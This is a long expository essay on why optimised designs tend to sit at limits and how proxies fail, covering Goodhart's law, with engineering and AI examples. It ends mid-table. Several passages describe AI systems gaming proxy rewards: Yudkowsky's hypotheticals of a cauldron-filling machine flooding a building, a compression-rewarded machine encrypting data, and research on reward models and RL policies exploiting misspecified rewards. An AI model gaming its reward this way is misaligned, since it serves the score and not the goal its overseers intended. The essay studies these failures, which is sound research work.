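Few engineering formulas are linear or convex throughout, but many are *monotonic*, which means that the result moves in only one direction as a parameter rises. This is often enough to put a design at a limit. If the score keeps improving as some parameter falls, then at the best design at least one rule must stop it from falling further, and the design sits exactly at that rule's limit. In *Model Boundedness*, Papalambros and Wilde routinely use this principle, which they call monotonicity analysis, to check design models. If no rule holds the parameter back, the model has no best design, which suggests that the modeller has left something out. They consider this the easiest and most common mistake in modelling. They also warn that the reasoning gives only conditions that a best design must meet if one exists, and that proving one exists can be hard.

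Williams and Cagan (1994), in *Activity Analysis*, automated this kind of reasoning and tried it on a hydraulic cylinder, an example Wilde introduced in 1975. The cylinder must deliver a force of at least 1,000 pounds and be as light as possible. The model represents weight by the outside diameter, which increases with the inside diameter and the wall thickness. The wall must be at least 0.05 inches thick, the fluid pressure can be at most 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi), and the stress in the wall can be at most 30,000 psi.

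Force is pressure times the area of the bore, so a cylinder that delivers more than 1,000 pounds could be narrower and therefore lighter. The best cylinder must deliver exactly 1,000. Similarly, the wall should get thinner until it reaches either the minimum thickness or the maximum stress. Using only the directions of such relationships, and none of the numbers, Williams and Cagan's program ruled out all but two possibilities:

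- force at its minimum and stress at its maximum
- force and thickness at their minimums and pressure at its maximum

With these numbers, no cylinder satisfies the conditions in the first line, so the answer comes from the second. The model's formulas give an inside diameter of about 1.13 inches and a stress of about 11,300 psi. Force, thickness and pressure are all at their limits, but the stress is far from its limit. A standard numerical solver took 46.3 seconds on the original problem and 8.1 seconds on the reduced one.

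Designs determined entirely by their limits seem to be common early in a project. In *Remarks on Sufficiency of Constraint-Bound Solutions in Optimal Design*, Papalambros (1993) observed that solutions to preliminary models often have as many active limits as design variables. He added that such models typically give little insight into trade-offs. This is probably because a rough model omits variables that would have favoured a design away from those limits.

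In other problems, only one of many similar parameters reaches its limit. *Optimal Design of Piping Systems for District Heating* (Phetteplace, 1995) studies networks in which a central plant pumps hot water to many buildings. Each building has a control valve that needs a minimum drop in pressure to work properly, and any larger drop wastes pumping energy. A single pump serves every building, so it must supply enough pressure for the one that needs the most. The analysis of *Constraint activity for consumer control valve pressure losses* shows that the valve at this "critical" building runs at exactly its minimum, while the others can run above theirs to absorb the surplus. In a network of a hundred buildings, perhaps only one valve is at its limit, even though a smaller drop would be better at every valve.

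The design can also be a plan over time. *Optimal control* is the mathematics of choosing how to set something like a throttle from moment to moment. If the setting enters the problem linearly, the best choice at almost every moment is usually one limit or the other, depending on the sign of a quantity that changes as the plan proceeds. Engineers call this *bang-bang control*. Suppose a car must travel 400 metres from standstill to standstill as fast as possible, and can speed up or slow down by at most 2 metres per second every second. The fastest plan is to accelerate fully for the first 200 metres and brake fully for the rest, which takes about 28 seconds. Intermediate settings can be best if the deciding quantity stays at zero for a while, because its sign then no longer determines the best setting.

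### Diminishing returns and interior optima

With a different score, the car's best journey no longer involves accelerating or braking at the limit. Suppose the driver has 40 seconds and wants the smoothest ride, where roughness at each moment is the square of the acceleration. Doubling the acceleration makes the ride four times as rough, so spreading the acceleration and braking over the whole journey makes it smoother. The best plan starts with an acceleration of 1.5 and lowers it steadily to −1.5 at the end, never reaching the limit of 2 in either direction.

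The same thing happens to the ship if each further unit of a feature adds less than the one before. With the score √a + √e, a ship with 5 units of each feature scores 4.47, and a ship with 10 of one and 0 of the other scores 3.16. The search should move units from armour to endurance as long as the last unit of armour adds less than the next unit of endurance would. It stops when the two are equal, which for this score is at 5 units of each.

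Diminishing returns don't guarantee an interior optimum, because the first unit of endurance may still add less than the tenth unit of armour. One example is the score ln(1 + a) + w × ln(1 + e), where ln is the natural logarithm and w is the weight on endurance. Both features have diminishing returns for any positive w. The best ship has 5 units of each if w is 1, and 9 of armour and 1 of endurance if w is 0.2. If w is 1/11 or less, the best ship again has 10 units of armour and no endurance.

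Whether a parameter's best value lies at its limit also depends on where that limit is. In the hydraulic cylinder, higher pressure allows a narrower bore, so raising the pressure limit at first raises the best pressure too. Above about 7,000 psi, however, the stress reaches its allowed maximum and the wall has to get thicker. By the model's formulas, the extra wall outweighs the saving from the narrower bore once the pressure passes 30,000 psi. (A real designer would need a better stress formula well before that, since this one assumes a thin wall.) The best pressure is therefore at the limit if the limit is 1,000 psi, but well inside the range if the limit is 50,000 psi. In general, the best value is at the limit when the allowed range ends before the point where going further would stop improving the score.

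The tendency towards extremes is strongest for scores with constant or increasing returns and for narrow ranges. It weakens as the score includes more opposing effects.

### Why "nearly"

Nothing so far explains why Lenat wrote "nearly", and a linear score can't explain it for the ten-unit ship. With the score a + w × e, the best ship has a = 10 and e = 0 whenever w is below 1, and a = 0 and e = 10 whenever w is above 1. No value of w makes a = 9 and e = 1 the only best answer. As w goes from 0.99 to 1.01, the best design jumps from one extreme to the other, although the best score rises only from 10 to 10.1. A small change in the rules can reverse a design completely, which may be part of why EURISKO's main ships lost their armour between 1981 and 1982.

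Adding a threshold to the score can make the best design nearly extreme. Suppose the score is a, plus a bonus of 3 for any ship with at least 1 unit of endurance. A ship with 10 units of armour and no endurance scores 10, and a ship with 9 and 1 scores 12. A second unit of endurance would take away a unit of armour without adding to the bonus, so 9 and 1 is the best split. Because the score jumps at the threshold, the corner theorem has to be applied to each side separately, where the score is linear. In effect, the threshold cuts the design space in two and creates a new corner at 9 and 1. The new corner's distance from the limit depends on the threshold. For example, a bonus of 8 for at least 5 units of endurance would make 5 and 5 the best split.

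Whole-number rules can have a similar effect. Suppose the score is a + 0.5e and armour comes only in plates of 3 units each. The ten-unit budget allows at most three plates, and the leftover unit goes to endurance, so the best design again has 9 units of armour and 1 of endurance. Whether the armour counts as extreme depends partly on how it is described, because it is one unit below the budget but at the maximum number of plates. Endurance is just above its minimum of zero either way.

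Unequal weights can also put the best design near a limit without making it jump when the weights change slightly. With the score a^0.95 × e^0.05, a ship with no endurance scores 0, so the best ship needs some, but endurance has so little weight that a small amount is enough. The best split is 9.5 for armour and 0.5 for endurance. For scores of this form with exponents that add up to 1, each feature's best share of the budget equals its exponent, so the best design changes gradually as the exponents change. Changing the exponents from 0.49 and 0.51 to 0.51 and 0.49 moves the best armour from 4.9 to 5.1, whereas a similar change in a linear score would move it from 0 to 10.

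The ship scores 8.2 at its best split, 8.1 at 9 and 1, and 7.9 at 9.9 and 0.1, then drops to 0 at the limit. A search that slightly overshoots the best split therefore loses little of the score unless it reaches the limit.

In all three examples, the optimiser's design lies a short distance from the limit because the score is highest there, not because the optimiser leaves a safety margin. People can also add a penalty to a score to keep solutions away from the corner, but a nearly extreme design doesn't by itself show that anyone did.

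### What chance alone would produce

A design with many parameters will have some of them near their limits even if nobody has optimised anything. Suppose a ship has 50 parameters, which was Lenat's estimate for his game, and someone sets each one at random, with every value in its range equally likely. Each parameter has a 10% chance of falling within 5% of either end of its range, so on average five of the 50 will. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. Finding one or even three such parameters in a winning design is therefore no evidence that the search pushed them there. This applies to Lenat's three examples if he chose them afterwards from about 50 parameters.

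The expected number can be much higher than five. Lenat thought that most of his parameters had about ten possible values. If all 50 did, a random ship would have, on average, ten parameters exactly at a limit and another ten one step away. Shared budgets have a larger effect. If 50 features divide a single budget at random, with every split equally likely, on average about 46 will get less than 5% of it each.

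The permitted range may also be far wider than the range anyone would consider. EURISKO's files allowed a ship up to one energy gun per 100 tons, so a ship of 11,100 tons could have anything from 0 to 111. Five guns would therefore count as "nearly extreme", even if a designer had chosen that number without any search because it seemed like plenty.

A count of parameters near their limits is therefore weak evidence of optimisation pressure unless the count is very high. If the 50 parameters are independent and uniform, about one random design in 40 has ten or more within 5% of an end, and about one in 300 has twelve or more. Agreement between separate searches is stronger evidence, because the chance that a given parameter falls within 5% of the same end in three random designs is only 1 in 4,000. But the searches should start from different places, because a shared starting point could also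 make them agree. A shared bias towards extremes, like EURISKO's heuristic R9, could do the same.

A more direct test is to move the limit and search again. If the limit was constraining the parameter, the parameter's best value should move with it. In the cylinder problem, lowering the minimum wall thickness from 0.05 to 0.04 inches would give a thinner wall, while raising the stress limit would not change the design, because the stress in the best cylinder is not close to that limit. The organisers of Lenat's tournament changed several rules at once between 1981 and 1982, so comparing the two fleets does not cleanly test the effect of moving one limit.

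Moving the limit can also help explain why a design is only nearly extreme. If the ship had 40 units instead of ten, the score with the bonus would give 39 and 1, the same distance from the limit as before, and the score with unequal weights would give 38 and 2, the same proportions as before. If the search stopped too early, more searching would change the result even with the limit fixed. The random search for the most armour came closer to 10, on average, with every extra draw. With the bonus for endurance, a longer search would settle at 9.

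## Theory: why a proxy tends to fail at its extremes

The corner theorem and related results concern only the score. Whether the winning design also serves the true goal depends on how the score differs from that goal. In the simplest case, the score omits something that matters to the goal.

### Omitted parameters and shared resources

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on systems that optimise a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k of them. Russell wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable.

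Leaving a parameter out of the score isn't enough to change its value, which is why Russell needed the word "often". Suppose the ten-unit ship also has a colour, and paint uses none of the ten units and has no effect on armour. With armour as the score, every colour scores the same, so a ship that starts grey can stay grey. Endurance is also missing from the score, but it competes with armour for the ten units, so the search puts them all into armour and leaves none for endurance.

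Even a very weak link between an omitted parameter and the score can determine that parameter's value. If black paint saved enough weight for an extra thousandth of a unit of armour, the best-scoring ship would be black, because colour would affect the score in no other way. A complete search would find this small gain, though one that stops early might miss it. Links can also push an omitted parameter up, or towards the middle of its range if raising it helps the score only up to a point.

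Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a general model of this situation. People value L parameters of the world and give a machine a proxy that includes fewer than L of them. The model makes the following assumptions:

- The true goal rises with every parameter.
- The cost of a state of the world also rises with every parameter, and only states within a fixed budget are possible.
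- Each parameter has a lower limit.
- The proxy rises with every parameter it includes.
- The search eventually makes the proxy as large as possible.

If the search settles on a final state, every omitted parameter is at its lower limit in that state. If an omitted parameter were above its limit, lowering it slightly would free some of the budget, which could be used to raise an included parameter a little. That would increase the proxy, so the search would not have settled.

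Their example is a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true goal is the sum of the four. None can fall below 0, and their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents users' finite attention. The score the system optimises includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the search shifts resources towards revenue and engagement quality, the total can rise to 20, with all four at 5. It then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 and the other two at 0. If all four had started at 1, for a total of 4, finishing at 14.1 would have been a large improvement, even with diversity and well-being at 0.

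Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore need further conditions to guarantee harm. For every level of true value u, the set of states that are within the resource limit and worth at least u, ignoring the parameters' lower limits, must be compact. Compact here means that the set includes its own boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction, so any large enough change to the world either exceeds the resource limit or brings the true value below u. Then, for any chosen u, maximising the proxy leaves people with a true value of u or less if the lower limit of an omitted parameter is low enough. The compactness condition tends to hold when each parameter's contribution to the true goal shrinks relative to the resources it uses as the parameter grows.

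Neth considers this condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the lower limit may stop the search before any harm occurs, as it did for the ranking system that started with 1 of each. It is too strong because it excludes every true goal with a worst possible value, although a proxy can clearly do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

His alternative, called Actual Balance, requires that some omitted parameter starts above its lower limit, and that every possible state with that parameter at its limit is worse than the starting state. A complete search drives the parameter to its limit, so maximising the proxy must then be worse than doing nothing. A ship that starts with armour and endurance both at 5 meets the condition if the true goal is a × e, because any ship without endurance is worth 0. It fails the condition if the true goal is 2a + e,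 because the all-armour ship is worth 20 and the starting ship 15. The condition comes close to assuming its conclusion, but a designer can check it by asking whether people would be worse off than today if the omitted parameter fell to its minimum.

These results describe the end of a complete search and do not show how soon the harm begins. The meta-review of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) also recorded a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. In the model, every parameter competes for the same budget, but in practice many compete only weakly, and a limited search may not change those.

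### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Omission is only one source of error. Scott Garrabrant's 2017 blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law and illustrates each with basketball. Garrabrant and David Manheim developed these forms in their 2018 paper.

| Form | How the proxy fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score is partly due to error | Height helps, but a random seven-foot person is probably not as good as the best player, who is shorter |
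| Extremal | Extreme cases differ from ordinary ones | The tallest person on record needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Changing the proxy does not change the goal | Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | Aspiring players lie about their height |

Neither the causal nor the adversarial form requires an extreme value. The causal form can occur even when the regulator understands the system correctly. For example, Manheim and Garrabrant note that building windmills where the wind is strongest can slow the wind enough to invalidate the original measurements. The adversarial form requires only that someone with different goals causes the failure, as British banks did in the 1970s when they competed for deposits.

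Extremal Goodhart comes in two kinds. In the first, *model insufficiency*, people learn a simplified relationship from ordinary cases, and it fails elsewhere. Suppose a designer has seen ten-unit ships with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of armour, whose true values are 0, 9, 16, 21 and 24. The best straight-line fit is 2 + 6a, where a is the number of armour units. It is within 2 points of the true values in this range, and its correlation with them is 0.98. But it predicts 62 for the all-armour ship, whose true value is 0. A search that used this line as its score would choose that ship.

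The second kind is a *change in regime*, where the relationship between the proxy and the target changes beyond some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Even an exact relationship between readings and storm damage, learned in ordinary weather, will then be wrong for the strongest storms.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* also describes a case in which the proxy fails because of limits on what is possible. The proxy and the goal follow a correlated normal distribution, except that only combinations inside a circle around the average can occur. Suppose both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of 0.7 and a circle of radius 5. When the proxy is 3, the goal averages about 2.1. This average peaks at about 2.4 when the proxy is near 3.75, roughly the highest proxy value expected in ten thousand random draws. It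 then falls because the circle excludes more of the high goal values. When the proxy is 4.9, the goal can't exceed 1, and when the proxy is 5, the goal must be 0.

In this example, a random search would need tens of billions of draws to reach 4.9, but a search that climbs step by step could get there quickly. A proxy that had always worked well for choosing among random candidates could therefore fail as soon as someone used it to guide a better search.

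### Selecting for error

Regressional Goodhart can occur without a boundary or unusual cases. Suppose all the candidate designs are equally good, and each one's score is its true value plus a random error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring design is then the one with the largest error. That error averages 1.54 with 10 candidates, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 therefore roughly doubles the overestimate without making the chosen design any better.

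Garrabrant calls this by far the most benign form, because the design with the highest score is still the best choice when designs differ in quality. A second measurement with an independent error can show how good the winner really is, which is why machine-learning developers set aside test data.

The blog post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* disputes that this is Goodhart's law. Height was an imperfect measure of basketball ability before anyone selected for it, and if seven-foot players are better on average than shorter ones, selection has not made it a worse measure. The post argues that the law should cover only failures beyond the error everyone already expects from an imperfect measure. It concedes that people may underestimate that error, because the highest values of two strongly correlated quantities usually belong to different cases. In reply, Manheim pointed to his paper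 with Garrabrant, which discusses this connection and treats the regressional form as the most fundamental of the four.

The critic is right about the simple model if Goodhart's law means that more selection makes things worse. But the model assumes that errors are equally large for every design. A proxy learned from ordinary cases will probably have larger errors for extreme designs, because there are fewer extreme cases to learn from.

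Suppose the scores of 90 ordinary designs have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of 10 extreme designs have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. If all 100 designs are equally good, an extreme design has the highest score about nine times in ten, only because the extreme designs' scores are less reliable. Even if each extreme design is 1 point worse than the ordinary ones, an extreme design still has the highest score nearly three times in four. Choosing the design with the highest score then loses about 0.7 points on average compared with choosing an ordinary design, while choosing at random loses only 0.1. Random error can therefore push a search towards extremes, and make a harder search give worse results, even when the score involves no trade-off.

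### Heavy-tailed errors

The size of the largest errors matters more than the size of typical ones. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function as x grows. The normal distribution is *light-tailed* because very large values are very rare. When the score is the goal plus an error, and only the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score is far more likely to come from a very large error than from a very good design.

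For example, suppose the true values of designs follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the error is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. The average true value is about 1.1 for designs with a score of 5, 0.4 for those with a score of 10, and 0.04 for those with a score of 100, which is barely above the average for all designs. If the errors were normal, independent and as widely spread as the true values, the average true value would be half the score at every score.

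In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more general versions of both results. They consider designs whose score exceeds a threshold, and assume the goal and the error are independent. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the average true value falls back to that of unselected designs as the threshold rises. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the outcome is no worse than not optimising. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper bound, the average true value grows without limit. They find a similar contrast when the search is restrained by a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far a trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of its starting model.

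To find out which kind of error real proxies have, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one with about 1.4 billion parameters and the other with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random text fragments, and the larger one to score another 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, although those for the larger model on random text were ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring text raised the larger model's reward only from an average of about 0.3 to 2.2.

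This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The tests measured the distribution of the reward, not of its error, because nobody could observe the true goal. The favourable theorems also assume that error and goal are independent, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. They warn that future rewards from other sources could have heavy-tailed errors. Capping the reward would prevent the catastrophic outcome they describe, since a bounded quantity can't have a heavy tail.

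### Yudkowsky's hypothesis about patches

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has proposed a broader hypothesis called *edge instantiation*. He expects that, for most scores people might give a highly capable machine to maximise, the best-scoring solution will lie at an edge of the design space and look bizarre to the people who wrote the score. For example, someone who wants people to be happy might reward a machine for producing smiles, and the machine might then turn all available matter into microscopic smiley faces. The score depends on the number of smiles but not their size, and smaller smiles use less matter, so the machine would make each one as small as possible.

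*Unforeseen maximum*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, breaks the mistake into steps. A programmer thinks of some options, sees that the highest-scoring one is also good, and has a machine maximise the score. The machine searches a larger set of options and finds one with a higher score but far less real value.

The page's example comes from a 2009 talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a machine for getting better at compressing its sensory data. He expected this to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would instead build devices that encrypted a regular stream of ones and zeros and then revealed the key, making data that had seemed random easy to compress. No parameter obviously reaches a limit in this example, so it is closer to a loophole like EURISKO's crew of 101.

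Yudkowsky also expects simple patches to fail. If a new rule excludes the best-scoring option, the next best will often be a similar one that is also bad. He imagines a machine that is given the task of filling a cauldron, is scored on the amount of water, and floods the building. After its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to move the water. Giving full marks for any full cauldron may not help either, because the machine could still keep adding water to raise the probability that the cauldron is full from 99.9% to 99.99%.

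Whether a patch fails depends on what it changes. Suppose the score is armour and parameters take whole-unit values. Banning the ship with 10 armour and no endurance produces one with 9 armour and 1 endurance, which has a true value of only 9. Requiring at least 5 endurance produces the best ship, with 5 of each. This rule works because it limits the omitted parameter directly, but the designer had to know that endurance mattered and roughly how much. If the score omits many parameters, each such rule protects only one, and a complete search still exploits the others. The argument is therefore strong when designers are likely to miss several important parameters and the search is powerful enough to exploit them. It doesn't establish how often both conditions hold.

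EURISKO's second win, after the organisers outlawed several of its tricks, provides some support, but it followed only one revision of one rulebook. Yudkowsky's own examples are imaginary. He hypothesises that edge instantiation will occur in advanced systems and resist simple fixes, but he doesn't claim that it can't be solved.

### Turning at a boundary

Edge instantiation describes the best-scoring solution, but not what happens as optimisation approaches it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of why performance on the true goal may improve at first and then decline. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state it encounters.

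Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. If there are finitely many states and actions, the points for all possible policies form a region with flat sides. Each corner represents a policy that always takes the same action in the same state. The total reward is a linear function of the coordinates, so by the corner theorem, some corner has the highest reward.

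To see why the true goal declines, imagine a map on which the proxy increases towards the north and the true goal increases in a direction 60 degrees east of north. A walker on open ground who wants to raise the proxy as fast as possible heads due north, and each metre adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the true goal. The walker then reaches a wall and can keep raising the proxy only by following it in a direction 60 degrees west of north. Each metre now adds 0.5 to the proxy and subtracts 0.5 from the true goal.

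If the wall had turned the walker 60 degrees east instead, every metre would have added 0.5 to the proxy and 1 to the true goal. A boundary therefore creates a risk that the true goal will decline, but the decline isn't certain. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the steepest path, so later boundaries turn the search further from its original direction and the risk grows. The risk is smaller if the proxy and the true goal point in similar directions.

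To estimate how often optimising a proxy harder lowers the true reward, researchers generated small artificial environments, such as grids to cross and cliffs to avoid. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended each pair in different proportions to create better and worse proxies. The true reward fell as optimisation pressure increased in 19.3% of the experiments, so declines were fairly common in these environments but far from universal. Because nobody chose these proxies for a purpose, the figure is not an estimate for real systems. It also counts even tiny declines.

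The same geometry gives a rule for stopping early. The rule requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true goal. The search stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum. At that point, some true goal within θ of the proxy would start to decline. For the walker, θ is 60 degrees and sin θ is about 0.87. The gain per unit of distance is 1 on open ground and 0.5 along the wall, so the rule stops the walker at the wall.

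The rule's main drawback is that it would do so even if the wall led east, where the true goal would have risen faster than before. In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline, but the average loss of true reward from stopping early ranged from about 10% to 44%, depending on the type of environment. The rule also relies on a correct value for θ. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the real angle is larger, the result may be as bad as with no rule.

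A proxy that is wrong about only one state can still lead to a very bad policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a machine with a final goal worth a large reward M and an intermediate state that is useful for reaching it. The proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of M/20 in the intermediate state. Reaching the final goal earns M once, but the machine must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn that much again. Staying in the intermediate state earns M/20 at every step. If M and the waiting time are large enough, the policy with the highest proxy reward never leaves that state.

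### When more optimisation stays harmless

More optimisation is harmless when the proxy and the true goal have the same maximum, as when the score is armour and the true goal is 2a + e. It is also harmless in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model if the machine can't alter the omitted parameters and the proxy correctly values everything else, because every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in the true goal.

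They also prove a more limited result for a machine that can alter the omitted parameters, but does so only to increase the ones in the proxy. If the proxy includes the parameters that raise the true goal most for the resources they use, small enough improvements in the proxy also improve the true goal. However, the designers must know which parameters those are, and the list can change as the search proceeds.

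Theories based on random error allow several outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, introduced the distinction between a weak regime, where optimising the proxy is useless, and a strong regime, where it is harmful. They showed that the tail of the error is critical in determining which one occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the classification and removed the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They study designs whose score exceeds a threshold as that threshold rises.

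| Outcome | Correlation between score and goal among selected designs | Average true value of selected designs |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | stays positive | approaches its maximum |
| Benign | falls to zero | approaches its maximum |
| Weak | not specified | stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | not specified | falls to its minimum |

The benign outcome shows that selecting for higher scores can keep helping even when the correlation between score and true value vanishes. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, this correlation falls to zero among the selected designs as the threshold rises, but their average true value keeps growing without limit.

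For a high threshold m, the average true value is approximately

m × (V + C) / (V + W + 2C),

where V is the variance of the goal, W is the variance of the error and C is the covariance between them. If V is 4, W is 1 and C is 0, the true value rises by about 0.8 for each additional point of threshold. If C is −1.5, it rises by 1.25, because a design with a high true value tends to have a negative error and must be even better to reach the threshold.

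With the variances reversed, so that V is 1 and W is 4, the result is 0.2 when C is 0 but −0.25 when C is −1.5. In the second case, more selection lowers the true value even though neither distribution has a heavy tail. A negative covariance like this could arise if effort spent on raising the score illegitimately left less for the true goal, as in the shared-resource problem.

When the error depends on the true value, the usual advice that lighter-tailed errors are safer can also be wrong. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the error is heavy-tailed and large errors occur mainly in designs with low true values. Selecting for high scores then drives the true value towards zero, its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. For instance, if the average true value of all designs is 1, the smallest possible error is 1, and the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x²,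 then designs with scores above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. If the chance is 1/x³, that average is about 0.000001. In real applications neither the goal nor the error can be observed directly, so Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies of which tasks have heavy-tailed scores.

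## Experiments on searches that design objects

When a search designs a wing or a molecule, the parameters are physical quantities such as thickness or length, so researchers can see which ones changed and by how much. They can also test the winning design under conditions that were not part of the score.

### Airfoils that fit their test conditions

An airfoil is the cross-section of a wing. In 1987 Mark Drela, an aerodynamicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used conventional methods to design the DAE-11 airfoil for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (Drela, 1998) describes his attempt to improve it with an optimiser. The optimiser tried to minimise the score, which was the drag calculated by an airflow simulation. The parameters were the heights of smooth waves that the optimiser could add to the surface.

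The first run held lift constant but did not restrict the shape. The airfoil soon became very thin and impossible to build. A wing needs thickness to make room for its structure, but the score measured only drag, so nothing stopped the optimiser from making the airfoil thinner. Drela had expected this, and for the next runs he fixed the angles of the front and rear edges, the thickness at two places, and the airfoil's tendency to twist the wing. Without the last constraint, the optimiser would have increased the twisting force so much that the wing would have needed a heavier structure.

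With these rules, drag at the chosen lift fell by 13% according to the paper, though the drag values it prints imply 16%. As Drela increased the number of parameters from 5 to 40, drag at that lift kept falling, but the improvement covered an ever narrower range of lift. Outside this range, the new airfoils had more drag than the original. Drela concluded that the airfoils became considerably worse in practice as the number of parameters grew.

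The cause was a small bump on the wing's surface. At the low speeds of a human-powered aircraft, air flows smoothly over the front of the wing and then separates from it, leaving a pocket of nearly still air called a separation bubble. The flow becomes turbulent and reattaches behind the bubble, and the turbulent mixing creates drag. The optimiser added a bump that filled the bubble and prevented most of the mixing. But the bubble moves when the lift changes. At lower lift, the air separates from the bump itself and forms a bigger bubble. At higher lift, the flow becomes turbulent ahead of the bump, so friction rises quickly and the wing stalls sooner.

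Drela next scored the airfoil at two values of lift, one at each end of the aircraft's expected range. The optimiser produced two bumps, one for each value, and the airfoil was still worse than the DAE-11 in practice, though by a smaller margin than before. With six values it produced six bumps. The drag penalties between the six values were small, and Drela thought that more test conditions would blend the bumps into a smooth surface. He estimated that the number of conditions must grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so a search with many parameters takes a lot of computation.

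The airfoil's thickness was moving toward an extreme value, but the height of the bumps was not. Each bump rose just far enough to reach the air flowing over the bubble, and a higher one would have been worse. The bumps scored well because of the choice of test conditions, so fixing the thickness removed the extreme solution without making the score a reliable measure of the wing's performance.

Drela found the same pattern in an airfoil for jet aircraft, the RAE-2822. When he fixed its thickness at a single point, drag fell by 40%, but the airfoil became thinner on average across the part that holds the wing's main beam. Constraining the strength of that whole part gave a more reasonable thickness and cut the drag coefficient by 37%, from 0.0178 to 0.0112, at 74% of the speed of sound, but drag rose considerably at lower speeds. When Drela scored the airfoil at four speeds, he got what he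 considered an attractive improvement on the original, apart from a few features such as a rather thin rear edge. An earlier study, *Application of numerical optimization to the design of advanced supercritical airfoils*, also avoided the increase in drag at lower speeds, by limiting drag at a second speed while minimising it at the main one. Designers can therefore avoid the failure if they know which conditions to include. All these improvements come from simulations, not wind-tunnel tests.

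### Structures that fail in two ways at once

A thin-walled column under a heavy load can fail by bowing along its whole length or by rippling in its walls. If its weight and length are fixed, a wider column resists bowing better, but its walls must be thinner, so they ripple at a lower load. At one width, both failures happen at the same load. Call that load 100, and let w be the column's width divided by that width. By the standard formulas, the column bows at a load of 100w² and ripples at 100/w⁴.

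| Relative width | Load for bowing | Load for rippling | Load at which the column fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81 | 152 | 81 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 121 | 68 | 68 |

An optimiser using only these formulas will return a width of 1, where the two failure loads coincide. But the formulas describe a perfect column, and real walls are slightly wavy. The waves grow as the load approaches the rippling load, which makes the walls less stiff and so reduces the column's resistance to bowing.

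Suppose the slight waviness has almost no effect until the load reaches 55% of the rippling load, but reduces the walls' stiffness by a quarter by the time it reaches 75%. The "best" column then bows at a load of 75. The column with a width of 0.9 is now the stronger of the two. It still carries 81, because that is only 53% of its rippling load.

*Mode Interaction in Structures* traces the history of this problem. The engineer van der Neut studied an early example, a column made of thin plates that can carry more load after they ripple. Bowing alone neither raises nor lowers the load the column can carry, so neither failure seems dangerous by itself. Together, though, they make the column sensitive to small flaws at certain ratios of the two failure loads. Michael Thompson and Giles Hunt later developed a general theory of structures whose failure loads coincide. The loss of strength in such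 structures often grows with a fractional power of the size of the flaw. If the power is two-thirds, a flaw a thousandth as large still causes a hundredth of the loss, so careful manufacturing helps less than one would expect.

In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico, Hunt and colleagues compressed five aluminium panels until they collapsed. The panels had three shapes, all designed with an optimisation program that used the theory of perfect structures. In every panel, different kinds of buckling interacted significantly during the final failure, which confirms that the interaction occurs in real optimised structures. Since all the designs came from the optimiser, the test doesn't show how much stronger or weaker a less optimised panel of the same weight would have been.

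The best column has a width inside the allowed range, where the two failure loads are equal. Its score is too high because the formulas leave out flaws. Adding a typical flaw to the calculation would make the best column slightly narrower.

### Simulated evolution

In digital evolution, a program makes many randomly changed copies of a set of designs, keeps those that score best, and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of unexpected results from people who run such programs. Some of these results involve extreme values, some bugs in the simulator, and some both.

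| What the researchers wanted | What evolved | Extreme value? | Simulator bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatures that walk | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over | Yes, height | No |
| Creatures that jump | A heavy "head" on a long pole that toppled and flipped | Yes, height | No |
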